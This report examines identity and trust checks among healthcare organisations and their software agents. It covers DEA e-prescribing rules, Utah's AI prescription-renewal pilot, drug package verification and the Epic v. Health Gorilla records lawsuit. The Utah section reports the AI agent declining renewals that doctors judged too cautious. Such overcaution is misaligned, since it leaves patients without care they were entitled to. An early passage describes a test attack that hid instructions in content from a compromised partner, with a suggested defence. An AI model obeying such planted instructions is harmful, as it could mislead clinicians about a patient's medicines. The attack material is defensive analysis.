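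ONC has also put off a change in HTI-5 that would have removed a ground for refusing third parties that want to modify records. For now, that makes a read-only rule like ATI's easier to defend.

### When the pharmacy's agent is false

The clinic can be deceived as well. Suppose a criminal publishes an agent card with the pharmacy's name but a different address, and the clinic's agent sends its request there. The criminal now has Garcia's name, date of birth and doctor, which were in the request. The clinic and the pharmacy therefore each have to authenticate the other before sending any patient information.

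The reply could do more harm than the leak. If Garcia takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the false list omits it, Dr Lee might prescribe an anti-inflammatory painkiller that can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin. A false list can also add a medicine, such as an opioid, which might lead a doctor to refuse pain relief to someone who needs it.

With SMART Backend Services, the clinic relies on the ordinary web certificate of the pharmacy's server, which works if the clinic starts with the right address. UDAP also has the server publish a signed description of itself, and the clinic's software can check that the signature leads back to an authority the community trusts. A forger with a lookalike web domain would fail that check.

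One attack in ATI's tests came from a compromised partner organisation, which supplied shared content containing a hidden instruction. The share of attempts stopped rose from 37% to 93% once the software checked for revoked partners, and to 100% in later runs. But the check works only after someone has discovered the compromise and revoked the partner. Until then, the clinic's agent would accept a medicine list from a genuine pharmacy that criminals control, and a hidden instruction in a free-text dosage note could mislead it further. The clinic can reduce the risk from hidden instructions by having ordinary software extract the drug, dose and date, and by keeping free text away from the language model.

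A genuine pharmacy can also return a misleading list. Its records cover only what it dispensed, so the list will miss anything Garcia bought elsewhere, and it won't show whether she took the tablets. An empty reply is especially dangerous because it could mean that she has no medicines on record, that the pharmacy found no match, or that it withheld entries under a stricter privacy law. The pharmacy's agent should at least distinguish a patient with no medicines from a failed search. It should also sign the reply together with the patient's details, the date and the number of the original request, so nobody can pass off an old list as a new one. Dr Lee should still ask Garcia at nine o'clock what she is taking.

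## How pharmacies already check prescribers and drug suppliers

HIPAA lets a pharmacy choose how to verify a clinic that asks for Maria Garcia's medicines. US law is more specific about two other exchanges. An electronic prescription for a controlled drug, such as an opioid, must be traceable to one licensed person. When a pharmacy or wholesaler asks a manufacturer whether a package of medicine is genuine, the manufacturer needs to know only that a licensed company is asking. Both systems are older and work without AI agents. In a live pilot in Utah, an AI agent renews ordinary prescriptions, with doctors checking every renewal in the first phase.

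### How a doctor signs for a controlled drug

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) regulates controlled substances, which are drugs with a potential for abuse and dependence. It sorts them into schedules, and Schedule II holds the riskiest ones that doctors can prescribe. Only practitioners registered with the DEA may prescribe controlled substances, and registration generally requires a state licence. The DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010) let practitioners prescribe them electronically. The current rules are in 21 CFR part 1311, and the full text is on the government's eCFR website as *Electronic Prescriptions*.

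The doctor first needs a signing credential. A federally approved provider must check the doctor's identity to level 3 on an older, four-level NIST scale. It must then issue the credential through two channels, such as email and post, so a thief who controls only the doctor's email cannot collect it. A hospital may instead check its own doctors by comparing each one with a government photo ID and confirming that the doctor's state licence and, if required, DEA registration are in good standing.

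Before the doctor can sign prescriptions with the credential, two people must grant permission in the prescribing software. In a doctor's practice, the second must be a DEA registrant who confirms the entry with their own credential. This prevents a dishonest administrator from setting up a prescriber alone.

Signing then takes five steps:

1. The software displays the patient, drug, strength, quantity and directions, with the doctor's name and DEA number.
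2. The doctor marks the prescription as ready to sign.
3. While the details are still on screen, the software warns that the next step is a legal signature and that only the named practitioner may complete it.
4. The doctor authenticates with two of three factors: something the doctor knows, a biometric such as a fingerprint, or a device separate from the computer.
5. The software digitally signs the record, archives it and sends the prescription. Any later change to the required contents cancels it.

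A doctor can sign several prescriptions with one authentication only if they are all for the same patient and the doctor has marked each one as ready. A doctor prescribing for forty patients therefore has to authenticate at least forty times. The repetition is tedious, but it makes it harder to approve a long queue of prescriptions without checking them.

The pharmacy sees little of this. If a doctor signs the prescription with a personal key and sends the signature along, the pharmacy's software verifies the signature and checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. Otherwise, the software only checks a data field indicating that the doctor signed, or shows that field to the pharmacist. Anyone who could inject a message into the system could fill in that field.

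The pharmacy can believe the field because the software at both ends is regulated. An outside auditor or certifier must approve each program before anyone uses it for controlled drugs, and again every two years or whenever a relevant function changes. The pharmacy relies on this closed system more than on any cryptographic proof it receives. An agent from an unknown company would have no such system behind it, so it would have to provide the proof itself.

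### Whether an AI agent could sign or assist

Part 1311 requires doctors to keep sole possession of the signing device and forbids them to share the password or biometric. A doctor who fails to secure them can lose their DEA registration. Doctors must report a missing device within one business day of discovering the loss. A doctor who doesn't may be held responsible for whatever a thief prescribes with it.

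An AI agent could easily type a practitioner's password and a code from a device, but the rules don't allow it to sign. The practitioner must keep sole possession of the device and complete the authentication, even if the ban on sharing credentials with "any other person" doesn't cover software. The agent couldn't obtain its own credential either. According to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* (2023), only individuals whose identity a provider has confirmed may receive one.

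The assistant's role is less clear. Part 1311 lets a doctor's "agent" enter the data for a prescription. The Drug Enforcement Administration explained what it means by an agent in its policy statement *Role of Authorized Agents in Communicating Controlled Substance Prescriptions to Pharmacies* (2010). It had human assistants in mind, such as a nurse or secretary. The statement doesn't mention AI, so the last column below is an interpretation.

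| Act | Human assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that the patient needs the drug | No | No |
| Prepare a prescription for the doctor to sign | Yes, if the doctor has specified its contents | Probably, as a tool the doctor uses |
| Phone in a Schedule III, IV or V prescription | Yes, on the doctor's express direction | Doubtful |
| Phone in an emergency Schedule II prescription | No, the doctor must call personally | No |
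| Fax a prescription the doctor has signed | Yes, where the rules allow faxes | Probably, as a tool the doctor uses |
| Sign the prescription | No | No |

The law defines an agent as an "authorized person". The DEA also draws on the common law of agency, under which an agent must agree to act for the principal and accept the principal's control. Software can't legally agree to anything, so an AI agent is unlikely to qualify. That matters little when the AI agent drafts a prescription, because the doctor still has to review and sign the draft. But the draft must follow the doctor's instructions. If the AI agent picked the drug and dose itself, it would be doing more than the DEA allows a human assistant to do.

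Phone calls are riskier because the pharmacist acts on what the caller says. A pharmacist who believes that an assistant is calling may have a duty to check that the prescription is legitimate. If an emergency Schedule II prescription comes from a doctor they don't know, the pharmacist must make a reasonable effort to confirm that a registered practitioner authorised it, for instance by ringing back. Ringing back is more important when a synthetic voice could be imitating the doctor.

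The policy statement also includes a sample agreement that works much like a paper mandate. It names the doctor, the DEA registration and the assistant, limits the assistant to the three permitted acts, and forbids further delegation. It ends if the doctor loses the registration, the assistant changes jobs or either of them revokes it. The DEA suggests giving copies to pharmacies that regularly hear from the assistant, and recommends that the doctor notify them when the agreement ends. A company could turn nearly all of this into a verifiable credential. This would mainly improve revocation, because a pharmacy with a paper copy learns that the assistant has been dismissed only if somebody tells it.

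### What a thief could do with a doctor's credential

If a thief steals a doctor's signing device and learns the password, the thief's prescriptions will pass every software check, because the software cannot detect who is holding the device. The pharmacist may still notice an odd dose or an unfamiliar patient, and has a legal duty to question a doubtful prescription.

The doctor mainly relies on a monthly log to discover the theft. Within seven days of the end of each month, the prescribing software must send the doctor a list of the controlled drugs prescribed in their name that month. The doctor might therefore not learn of a prescription forged on 1 January until 7 February, 37 days later. The doctor can ask for a log sooner, but has little reason to if they still have the device. A doctor who finds a prescription they did not sign has one business day to tell the DEA.

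A criminal who passes the identity check in the doctor's name would be harder to catch. The provider would issue a genuine credential to the wrong person, and if the criminal used it in separate software, the log would go to the criminal. The strong signing procedure would make things worse by giving pharmacies good reason to trust the forged prescriptions. An issuer could make the same mistake with a company's agent.

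### Utah lets an AI agent renew prescriptions

Utah's pilot covers less dangerous drugs and gives the AI agent a larger role. Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew existing prescriptions through a chatbot run by Doctronic, a health technology company. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft.

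The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new medicine or change a dose. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. They include statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and thyroid tablets, but no controlled substances. Some, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, can still do serious harm.

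Most of the identity checks concern the patient. An outside firm verifies the patient's identity to the middle of NIST's three current levels, partly to stop anyone from collecting extra refills through several accounts. The patient then photographs the old label or pill bottle, and the software checks the name on it against the verified identity. Doctronic next queries Surescripts for the latest prescription, and a doctor takes over if the dose or schedule has changed. The agent asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness before deciding whether to recommend renewal.

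The original plan had three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Utah has since tightened the requirements for moving to phase 2. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines must now go through phase 1, and the office must approve the move. This is sensible, because 250 successful statin renewals would be weak evidence about renewing blood thinners. The original drug list has at least nine classes. If the groups follow those classes, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups can advance. The state also removed two drugs from the list, the headache medicine butalbital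 and the heart rhythm drug flecainide.

### Whose name is on the renewal

The pharmacist sees that an AI system generated the renewal and can contact a doctor at Doctronic directly. The order carries the NPI, or billing number, of a licensed physician who oversees the system. This physician doesn't have to be the doctor who first prescribed the medicine, but Doctronic can provide the original doctor's details on request.

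The DEA's rules require the doctor named on an opioid prescription to look at that prescription and sign it. But in phase 2 of the Utah pilot, the doctor named on a renewal may have approved only the protocol that the software follows, and may not see the renewal until after the patient has the tablets.

In the agreement, Utah's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor solely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. That promise is hard to reconcile with the state's FAQ, which says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". Patients can still sue, but the doctor risks less than one who signs in the usual way, so the name gives a pharmacist less assurance.

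The NPI doesn't prove that a renewal came from Doctronic either, because a forger could copy both the public number and the AI label. The pharmacy has to rely on the system that delivers the prescription to show where it came from, and if in doubt, it should call back on a number it already has.

### Results and current status

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The agent declined the other 28% of requests, and doctors considered 31% of those refusals too cautious.

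For every 1,000 requests, that comes to 720 recommended renewals, of which about 22 satisfied neither doctor. In phase 2, those 22 could have gone straight to the pharmacy. The agent would also have turned away about 87 patients whom a doctor would not have. The figures come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own doctors. The state has begun an independent review.

The cautious refusals are the less harmful mistake, since a doctor can still renew the prescription. Doctronic plans to tune the system to approve more renewals, which could be risky if it also approves more bad ones. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the company expects to sample only 10% of cases in phase 2, although the original agreement called for a review of every decision.

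About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but an identity check also has to work against deliberate attackers.

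In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the pilot agreement only afterwards and called for the program's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the program's five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors. The state and the medical board have since set up a joint working group.

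Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase 1, with doctors approving every renewal. Its first term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. Two other companies, Legion Health and August AI, also have refill pilots in Utah. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state added three more health pilots in October, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review.

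### Asking a manufacturer about a package

A pharmacy also has to make sure that the medicines it buys are genuine. Suppose it receives 50 packages of a blood thinner, and a pharmacist notices that the print on the labels looks wrong. The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires the pharmacy to set the packages aside and investigate. It must check the codes on at least three packages or 10% of the suspect stock, whichever is more, so in this case it must check at least five.

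Each package has a two-dimensional barcode containing a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date. The company that assigned the code, normally the manufacturer, has the records needed to check it. A pharmacy may stock products from hundreds of manufacturers, so the industry uses verification routing services to find the right one:

1. The pharmacy scans the barcode, and its software puts the four items into a standard request.
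2. Its routing service looks up the product code in a directory, which gives the address of the system that answers for that product. The services share directory entries, so the pharmacy needs to join only one.
3. The routing service sends the request to that address.
4. The manufacturer's system compares the four items with its records.
5. The answer goes back to the pharmacy, often within seconds. The law generally allows the manufacturer 24 hours.

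If the code doesn't match, the pharmacy has strong evidence of a problem. A match is weaker evidence that the package is genuine, because a counterfeiter can copy one real barcode onto 1,000 fake packages, and each would match. The manufacturer might detect the copying if several pharmacies asked about the same serial number, but a single pharmacy can't see the other pharmacies' queries.

### How a company proves that it has a licence

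Companies covered by the act may trade medicines only with authorised partners. To be authorised, a manufacturer needs a valid registration with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a wholesaler needs a licence and must report it to the FDA, and a pharmacy needs a state licence. A manufacturer must answer queries from authorised partners but has no duty to answer queries from anyone else. If anyone could ask, a counterfeiter could submit invented serial numbers until one matched and then print it on packages.

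The manufacturer therefore has to check the licence of a pharmacy it may never have dealt with. The Open Credentialing Initiative, an industry group, designed an authorised-trading-partner credential for this purpose, based on verifiable credentials and DIDs. An issuer confirms the pharmacy's legal identity, checks its licence with the state, and then signs a credential, which the pharmacy stores in a digital wallet. When the pharmacy sends a query, the wallet attaches a signed proof that the pharmacy holds the credential. The manufacturer's system checks this proof as it would for any other verifiable credential.

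The manufacturer can attach its own credential to the answer, which protects the pharmacy from an impostor that approves counterfeit packages. Dr Lee's clinic needs similar protection from a false medicine list.

The credential has two limits that would also matter for agents. If the state suspends the pharmacy's licence on Monday and the issuer doesn't check again until Friday, the credential will keep working for four days. The credential also doesn't show that the pharmacy has the package, although the manufacturer's duty covers only requesters that possess or control the product. The recipient has to take the requester's word for this, as it does for the purpose of a medical request.

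Congress set 27 November 2023 as the date for electronic tracing and verification of individual packages. The FDA gave companies another year and then set later dates for eligible ones:

| Company | End of the FDA's exemption |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesale distributors | 27 August 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies | 27 November 2025 |
| Pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians | 27 November 2026 |

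These dates don't require anyone to use the new credential. Manufacturers can check a licence in other ways, such as looking it up in a public database. Companies have adopted the routing services more widely than the credentials.

### A person's signature or a company's licence

An AI agent would fit into package verification much more easily than into prescribing. The manufacturer cares whether the pharmacy has a licence, and software already sends the queries. If the pharmacy's agent noticed the odd labels and sent the five queries itself, the manufacturer's check would be the same. For an opioid prescription, the rules require a particular person to look at a screen and sign, so an agent acting alone would defeat the purpose of the rules.

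The company credential doesn't show who within the company acted. If someone at the pharmacy used its credential to test serial numbers for a counterfeiter, the manufacturer would know which pharmacy was responsible but not which employee or agent. The pharmacy would need its own logs to find out. A doctor's signature identifies the person immediately, but the doctor has to be there to sign.

The clinic's request for Garcia's medicines needs elements of both. A company credential could show that the clinic has a licence, but it wouldn't connect Dr Lee to Garcia, and a fingerprint check would mean waking Dr Lee at 11 p.m. Dr Lee could instead sign the next day's appointment list before going home, and the clinic's agent would then send only Garcia's signed entry with its request. Dr Lee could still sign a false entry, but doing so would put Dr Lee's medical licence at risk.

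## Medical records released to requesters accused of posing as care providers

If Dr Lee signed each day's appointment list, a pharmacy would have some evidence that Maria Garcia was a patient. The two national frameworks for exchanging US medical records do not require such evidence. A requester states that it is treating the patient, and the hospital's software normally sends the record.

On 13 January 2026, Epic, a major health record software company, sued a group of companies that it accuses of abusing this arrangement. Three health systems (Trinity Health, UMass Memorial Health and Reid Health) and the health technology provider OCHIN joined Epic in the suit. The main defendant is Health Gorilla, a health data network that connected the other defendants to the frameworks.

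The case is ongoing. It involves ordinary software that sends requests over a network, and no AI agents negotiated with each other. It is relevant to agents because an agent that asks for a medical record makes the same two claims, about who it works for and why it is requesting the data.

### How a request reaches a hospital

The frameworks are sets of contracts and technical rules that let care providers fetch records from each other without a separate agreement for every pair. Private organisations created Carequality. Congress created the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), and the federal government operates it, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026). Carequality reports that more than 600,000 care providers, 50,000 clinics and 4,200 hospitals use its framework, and that it carries 1.2 billion documents a month, according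 to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's lawsuit against Health Gorilla raises broader issues*.

A clinic joins a framework through a company called an implementer. Contracts bind both the implementer and the members it brings in. Epic and Health Gorilla, which are opponents in court, also compete with each other as implementers. Health Gorilla is also one of TEFCA's qualified health information networks, which connect TEFCA's members to each other.

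Suppose Dr Lee's clinic wants Garcia's records from a hospital in another state:

1. The clinic's software writes a request with Garcia's name, date of birth and other details, the clinic's identity, and a code for the purpose, in this case treatment.
2. The clinic's implementer passes the request to the hospital's.
3. The hospital's software checks that the request came over a recognised connection and looks for a matching patient.
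4. If it finds one, it sends back a list of documents, and the clinic's software downloads the ones it wants.

Usually nobody at the hospital reads the request. Both frameworks generally require members to answer requests made for treatment, but give them more freedom to ignore requests made for most other purposes. HIPAA allows a hospital to release records for treatment without the patient's signature, and a hospital that refused could face a complaint of information blocking. A requester therefore has a strong reason to choose the treatment code, whatever it plans to do with the record.

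The hospital relies on the implementer to have checked that the clinic is real. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the implementer must vet applicants and ensure that they use the framework for legitimate treatment. But the implementer has a commercial reason to admit applicants, because they are also its customers.

### What Epic and the health systems allege

The plaintiffs allege that Health Gorilla enabled other companies to take and profit from nearly 300,000 patient records held by organisations that use Epic's software. Epic (2026) adds that the companies took an unknown number from other organisations, including the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to the complaint, the requesters said they were treating patients and then used the records for other purposes, such as finding potential clients for lawyers who bring mass injury claims.

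The plaintiffs allege that the defendants hid behind shell companies, fictitious websites and sham billing numbers (NPIs), and that when one company was caught, the people behind it set up another. They also accuse the defendants of adding meaningless data to patients' records to make it look as if treatment had taken place. If they did, the false entries endangered patients, because a doctor might rely on them. At the least, the entries would waste the doctor's time.

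The most detailed example concerns RavillaMed, which offers care management for chronic conditions. The plaintiffs say it obtained more than 17,000 patient records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, and sent back far fewer. They also point to stock photographs and missing contact details on its website. None of this proves fraud, and RavillaMed calls the allegations baseless.

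### Health Gorilla's defence

Health Gorilla denies the allegations and says it acted in good faith. It told Fierce Healthcare that Epic had raised concerns about four companies three months before suing, and that it had responded promptly. Its chief executive, Bob Watson, said that Health Gorilla suspended the connections in question as soon as it learned of the allegations, and that it began an investigation.

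On 26 February Health Gorilla asked the court to dismiss the case. Keeler (2026), in *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, sets out its arguments:

- Epic had to use the frameworks' own dispute process before going to court.
- Epic and the health systems have no contract rights that they can enforce against Health Gorilla.
- The complaint identifies no specific false statement by Health Gorilla.
- At most, the complaint alleges that Health Gorilla should have known about the fraud, not that it did know.
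- The plaintiffs' losses are the costs of investigations they chose to carry out.

RavillaMed and LlamaLab, another accused requester, filed their own motion, which relies only on the argument about the dispute process. Carequality's contract lets a member skip that process if it believes someone will cause irreparable harm and it seeks an immediate court order to prevent it. The defendants say Epic didn't ask for such an order when it sued. Keeler considers this argument extremely strong, although winning on it might only send the dispute back to the frameworks.

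The argument about knowledge matters more for designing identity checks. If an implementer is liable only for fraud it actually knows about, it is safer asking customers few questions. If it is liable for everything a customer later does with a record, it will turn away small or unusual applicants, because one bad customer could cost more than hundreds of good ones bring in. A duty to investigate clear warning signs would avoid both problems, but somebody would have to define those signs in advance.

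Health Gorilla also accuses Epic of using its market power to control access to medical data, and says the suit will deter competitors and customers from trying new ways to share records. Particle Health, another data company, made a similar accusation in a 2024 antitrust suit against Epic. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit* reports that the judge dismissed some claims but allowed those about monopolisation to proceed.

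Epic answers that the abuse itself endangers record exchange. It says some providers have considered limiting their use of the frameworks or leaving them. Both sides may be right. Hospitals will share less if they think companies that sell to lawyers are reading their records, and small companies will lose access if a large competitor can decide which of them looks like a real provider.

### GuardDog's admission

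GuardDog Telehealth, a customer of Health Gorilla, settled in March. MedCity News' *Why The Epic-Health Gorilla Case Just Got Juicier* (2026) quotes a filing in which GuardDog admitted that it had meant to provide chronic care and remote monitoring "but that did not happen". Instead, throughout its existence, it had requested, reviewed and summarised medical records and provided them to law firms. It also admitted that a predecessor company had provided records to law firms from 2022 to 2024.

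The admission doesn't settle what Health Gorilla knew. GuardDog said only that it "understood and believed that Health Gorilla was aware" of its business. Health Gorilla replied that GuardDog never claimed to have told it about any use other than treatment, and that GuardDog had refused to cooperate when Health Gorilla and the networks tried to investigate it.

Days later the two companies issued a joint press release in which GuardDog's co-owner, Justine Hanna, said the company had always told Health Gorilla its services were for treatment "and they were". She added that patients had signed HIPAA authorisations, whether or not they had hired a law firm. Health Gorilla says it has recordings of 21 meetings in which GuardDog described its work the same way. That description is hard to reconcile with the court filing, but it supports Health Gorilla's claim that GuardDog misled it. The case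 also shows that the word "treatment" establishes little, because a company can use it for work that goes to a law firm.

On 20 March Judge Fernando Olguin entered the agreed order, according to Epic's *Federal Court Enters Judgment and Issues Permanent Injunction Against GuardDog* (2026). The order permanently bars GuardDog from requesting records through TEFCA or Carequality and requires it to delete what it obtained through them. GuardDog had a week to do so and paid no damages, according to *Epic v. Health Gorilla: GuardDog Rolls Over*. The order leaves the claims against the other defendants in place.

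### SelfRx and the patients' lawsuits

Epic has dropped its claims against another defendant, SelfRx, which manages care for chronic conditions. Epic had accused it of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. Olsen (2026) reports in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* that SelfRx now says it doesn't know who took them. The requester's identity may therefore be uncertain for more than a third of the records in the original complaint.

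Patients have sued too. On 7 August the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges that decides whether to bring similar lawsuits together, sent nine lawsuits to a single judge in southern Florida. The plaintiffs in all nine seek to represent patients nationwide. The panel said it also intended to add Epic's case, though the parties could object.

Some of the patients are suing Epic and the hospitals for failing to protect the records. Trinity Health and Reid Health are plaintiffs in California and defendants in other cases. A relying party that follows the network's rules and trusts the implementer can still be sued over the data it released.

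None of these orders decides whether Health Gorilla knew what its customers were doing. The California court had scheduled a hearing on the company's motion to dismiss for 23 April. In August, the panel still listed the question of what the company knew as one for the courts to resolve.

### Which check failed

The plaintiffs don't claim that anyone broke the encryption or forged a connection. Health Gorilla had connected the requesters, so hospitals' software recognised their requests and answered them. The five questions that a company should ask about another company's agent help to locate the problem:

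| Question | Position in this case |
|---|---|
| Which software is this? | The requests came over valid connections, though SelfRx says it doesn't know who took the records linked to it |
| Which company does it act for? | The plaintiffs allege shell companies and sham provider numbers |
| What may it do? | Members could request records for treatment |
| For what purpose does it ask? | GuardDog admitted that its business was supplying law firms; Health Gorilla and RavillaMed deny wrongdoing |
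| Is its permission still valid? | The requesters were still connected when they asked |

The dispute is mainly about the second and fourth rows, which need different remedies. A shell company lies about what it is, whereas a licensed clinic can truthfully identify itself and still sell the records.

Stronger signatures would have done very little about either. If GuardDog had signed every request with a key locked in hardware, the hospital would have known for certain that GuardDog was asking and had stated "treatment" as the purpose. Both facts were true, and the hospital would still have sent the record.

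SelfRx may be the exception. If someone else used its name or connection, a key that only SelfRx held would have made that harder, and a log of signed requests would help show whether the requests came from its systems.

### Vetting applicants before they join

An implementer could check a clinic's licence with the state, call the named clinicians on phone numbers from the licensing board, and ask who owns the company. These steps would expose many fictitious clinics, including any that had a provider number but no licence. They would be less effective against a company like GuardDog, which said it had intended to provide care, because an applicant's plans are hard to verify.

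Charging for the review would deter small practices more than impostors. Suppose an impostor earns $5 a record and takes 10,000 records before anyone notices. A $2,000 review fee would be only 4% of the $50,000 it makes. For a doctor in a solo practice who requests 500 records a year, the same fee would add $4 to each request in the first year. The review should therefore depend on evidence that is hard to buy, and large members could share the cost of the review.

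The other burden is delay, because a new practice needs old records most in its first weeks, when every patient is new to it. If a full review takes a month, the implementer could let the practice start with a low daily limit and raise it after the review. A limit of 30 patients a day would hardly inconvenience one doctor, but an impostor would need 334 days to take 10,000 records.

### Evidence that the patient is being treated

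The hospital could ask for evidence beyond a purpose code, such as an appointment entry signed by the doctor. This would help against a dishonest employee at a real clinic. It wouldn't stop a sham clinic, which could sign any number of false appointments, so some of the evidence has to come from outside the clinic.

Patients could confirm a request for their records by answering a text message, but some have no mobile phone, and others are unconscious when the doctor needs the record. If emergency requests skip this check, impostors will label their requests as emergencies, so somebody would have to review emergency requests afterwards.

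A patient's signed authorisation also has to cover how the record will be used. GuardDog says its patients signed authorisations. A patient may well agree to let a law firm see a record, and the firm can then request it openly, but it shouldn't use a treatment code to get an automatic answer.

Don Rucker, a former head of the federal health technology office who now works for 1upHealth, argues in Fierce Healthcare for a return to requiring permission. He says a company shouldn't get the data if it has neither permission from the patient, the provider or the insurer nor a signed business agreement. He favours systems in which those parties control access directly and can audit it. Requiring permission would make it less useful to claim a false purpose, but it would also bring back some of the paperwork that the frameworks were built to remove, and small clinics have the fewest people to do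 it. If collecting a confirmation takes one minute per patient, a practice that sees 30 patients a day loses half an hour of staff time.

### Watching for unusual requests

Thousands of requests from a false clinic may look odd together even if each one looks normal. RavillaMed's alleged total for August 2025, for example, was 17,000 records. A doctor who sees 20 patients on each of that month's 21 weekdays has 420 appointments. If every record belonged to a different patient, the company would need about 40 such doctors to see them all. An implementer could compare that figure with the number of clinicians the company has.

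A company that requests many records and returns few may be legitimate. One that manages chronic conditions remotely can enrol many patients at once without seeing any of them in person, and a new practice might request 2,000 histories in its first month and return almost nothing because it has not treated anyone yet. A rule that automatically blocked members for taking more records than they gave would affect such companies first. It would also be easy to evade, because a fake clinic could send back junk, as the plaintiffs say the defendants did.

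A better response to a strange pattern is a small random check. The implementer picks 20 of the member's recent requests and asks those patients whether the clinic is treating them. If every request is false, the first reply will probably expose it. If one in ten is false, the check has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one. Patients forget names and may not recognize the company a specialist works for, so one "no" should lead to questions rather than expulsion.

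The clinic would have to explain a few cases, which might take an afternoon. This is far less work for an honest small provider than confirming every patient, and the implementer would learn more from the explanations than from another certificate.

The implementer earns money from its members, so it shouldn't be the only one monitoring them. Hospitals and rival implementers also see the requests, and Epic based much of its complaint on them, but a rival has its own reason to find fault. An independent reviewer could take reports from everyone and choose the sample, so that neither the implementer nor a rival decides the result.

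### Removing members who break the rules

Removal stops future requests, but ordering GuardDog to delete its copies doesn't by itself delete the copies law firms already hold. The time between the first suspicious request and the suspension therefore matters more than the severity of the final penalty.

A company's owners can easily escape a ban on its name if they can reapply under another. GuardDog's predecessor had been supplying law firms for two years before GuardDog began operating. Implementers would need to share a list of the people who own and run expelled companies and check new applicants against it. Such a list can do lasting damage to someone named by mistake, or to a nurse who merely worked for an expelled company, so each entry needs supporting evidence, a way to appeal and an end date.

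Wrongful suspension is also worse for a small practice than for a hospital group, which can hire lawyers and may have another way to get the same records. A doctor who loses access for three weeks has to rely on what patients remember. Except in an emergency, the implementer could first cut the member's daily limit, then suspend the member only if it fails to explain its requests within a few days. Carequality has used a milder penalty than expulsion before, when it imposed a corrective action plan on Particle Health after a dispute about whether some of Particle's customers had requested records for treatment. Epic says the judge in the antitrust case called the plan entirely reasonable.

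### Changes to oversight

A court banned GuardDog from using the frameworks, which is the clearest change so far in who may use them. ONC has also rolled out new oversight efforts for TEFCA, according to a headline in Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability*.

Carequality told Fierce Healthcare that its members already face rigorous legal, governance and technical requirements, and that implementers have been responsible for making their connections comply. Tighter written rules will change little if implementers still enforce them on their own customers and nobody checks the result.

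Keeler, who advises on health data exchange at the consultancy HTD Health, warns that stricter enforcement could also affect companies unlike those in the case, whether through a broad ruling on the meaning of "treatment" or strict liability for later misuse. Some telehealth firms, for example, both treat patients and retrieve their records for other uses. A single purpose code cannot accurately describe such a firm, so the firm would have to send a separate request for each use, and hospitals could refuse some of them.

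## An insurance claim handled by several companies' agents

A hospital that releases a record relies on one implementer to vet the requester, but an insurance claim can involve half a dozen companies. The last company to handle the claim may have to rely on checks made by firms it has never dealt with.

In March 2026 the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops identity specifications, published Glover's *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*. It follows a hypothetical car insurance claim from the first report to the payment, with an agent acting for each party. The research behind the scenario, presented in *Agentic Trust Requirements* (Glover, 2026), consisted of a literature review and interviews with industry and technology experts between October 2025 and January 2026.

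Glover expects major European insurers to start research and development in 2027 and to have end-to-end claims automation in production by 2032. The interviewees named Lemonade and Allianz among the insurers that already automate simple claims. Networks in which any company's agent can deal with any other's are about seven to ten years away. Better AI models may not bring these dates forward much, because the barriers Glover lists are old systems, fragmented data and a lack of common standards.

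### Who authorises each agent

Suppose a driver is injured in a collision with another car. The driver's agent sends the insurer proof of the policy, photographs and a police report. The insurer's agent checks the cover and passes the case to a loss adjuster, who assesses the damage. The adjuster's agent asks several repairers for estimates, and a medical provider's agent sends its bills. If the claim is large, the insurer's agent notifies a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers against large losses. The reinsurer's agent confirms that the reinsurer will pay its share, and a payment agent sends the money.

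| Agent | Who authorises it | What it may do | What the recipient should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's | The driver | File this claim | The policy is genuine and belongs to the driver |
| Insurer's | The insurer | Approve simple claims and pass on the rest | The insurer stands behind the request |
| Adjuster's | The insurer, through the adjusting firm | Collect estimates and negotiate within limits | The insurer gave the firm this authority |
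| Repairer's | The repairer | Offer a repair at a price | The repairer has a licence and insurance |
| Medical provider's | The provider | Submit bills and relevant treatment details | The provider has a licence |
| Reinsurer's | The reinsurer | Confirm cover under its contract | The reinsurer has agreed to pay its share |

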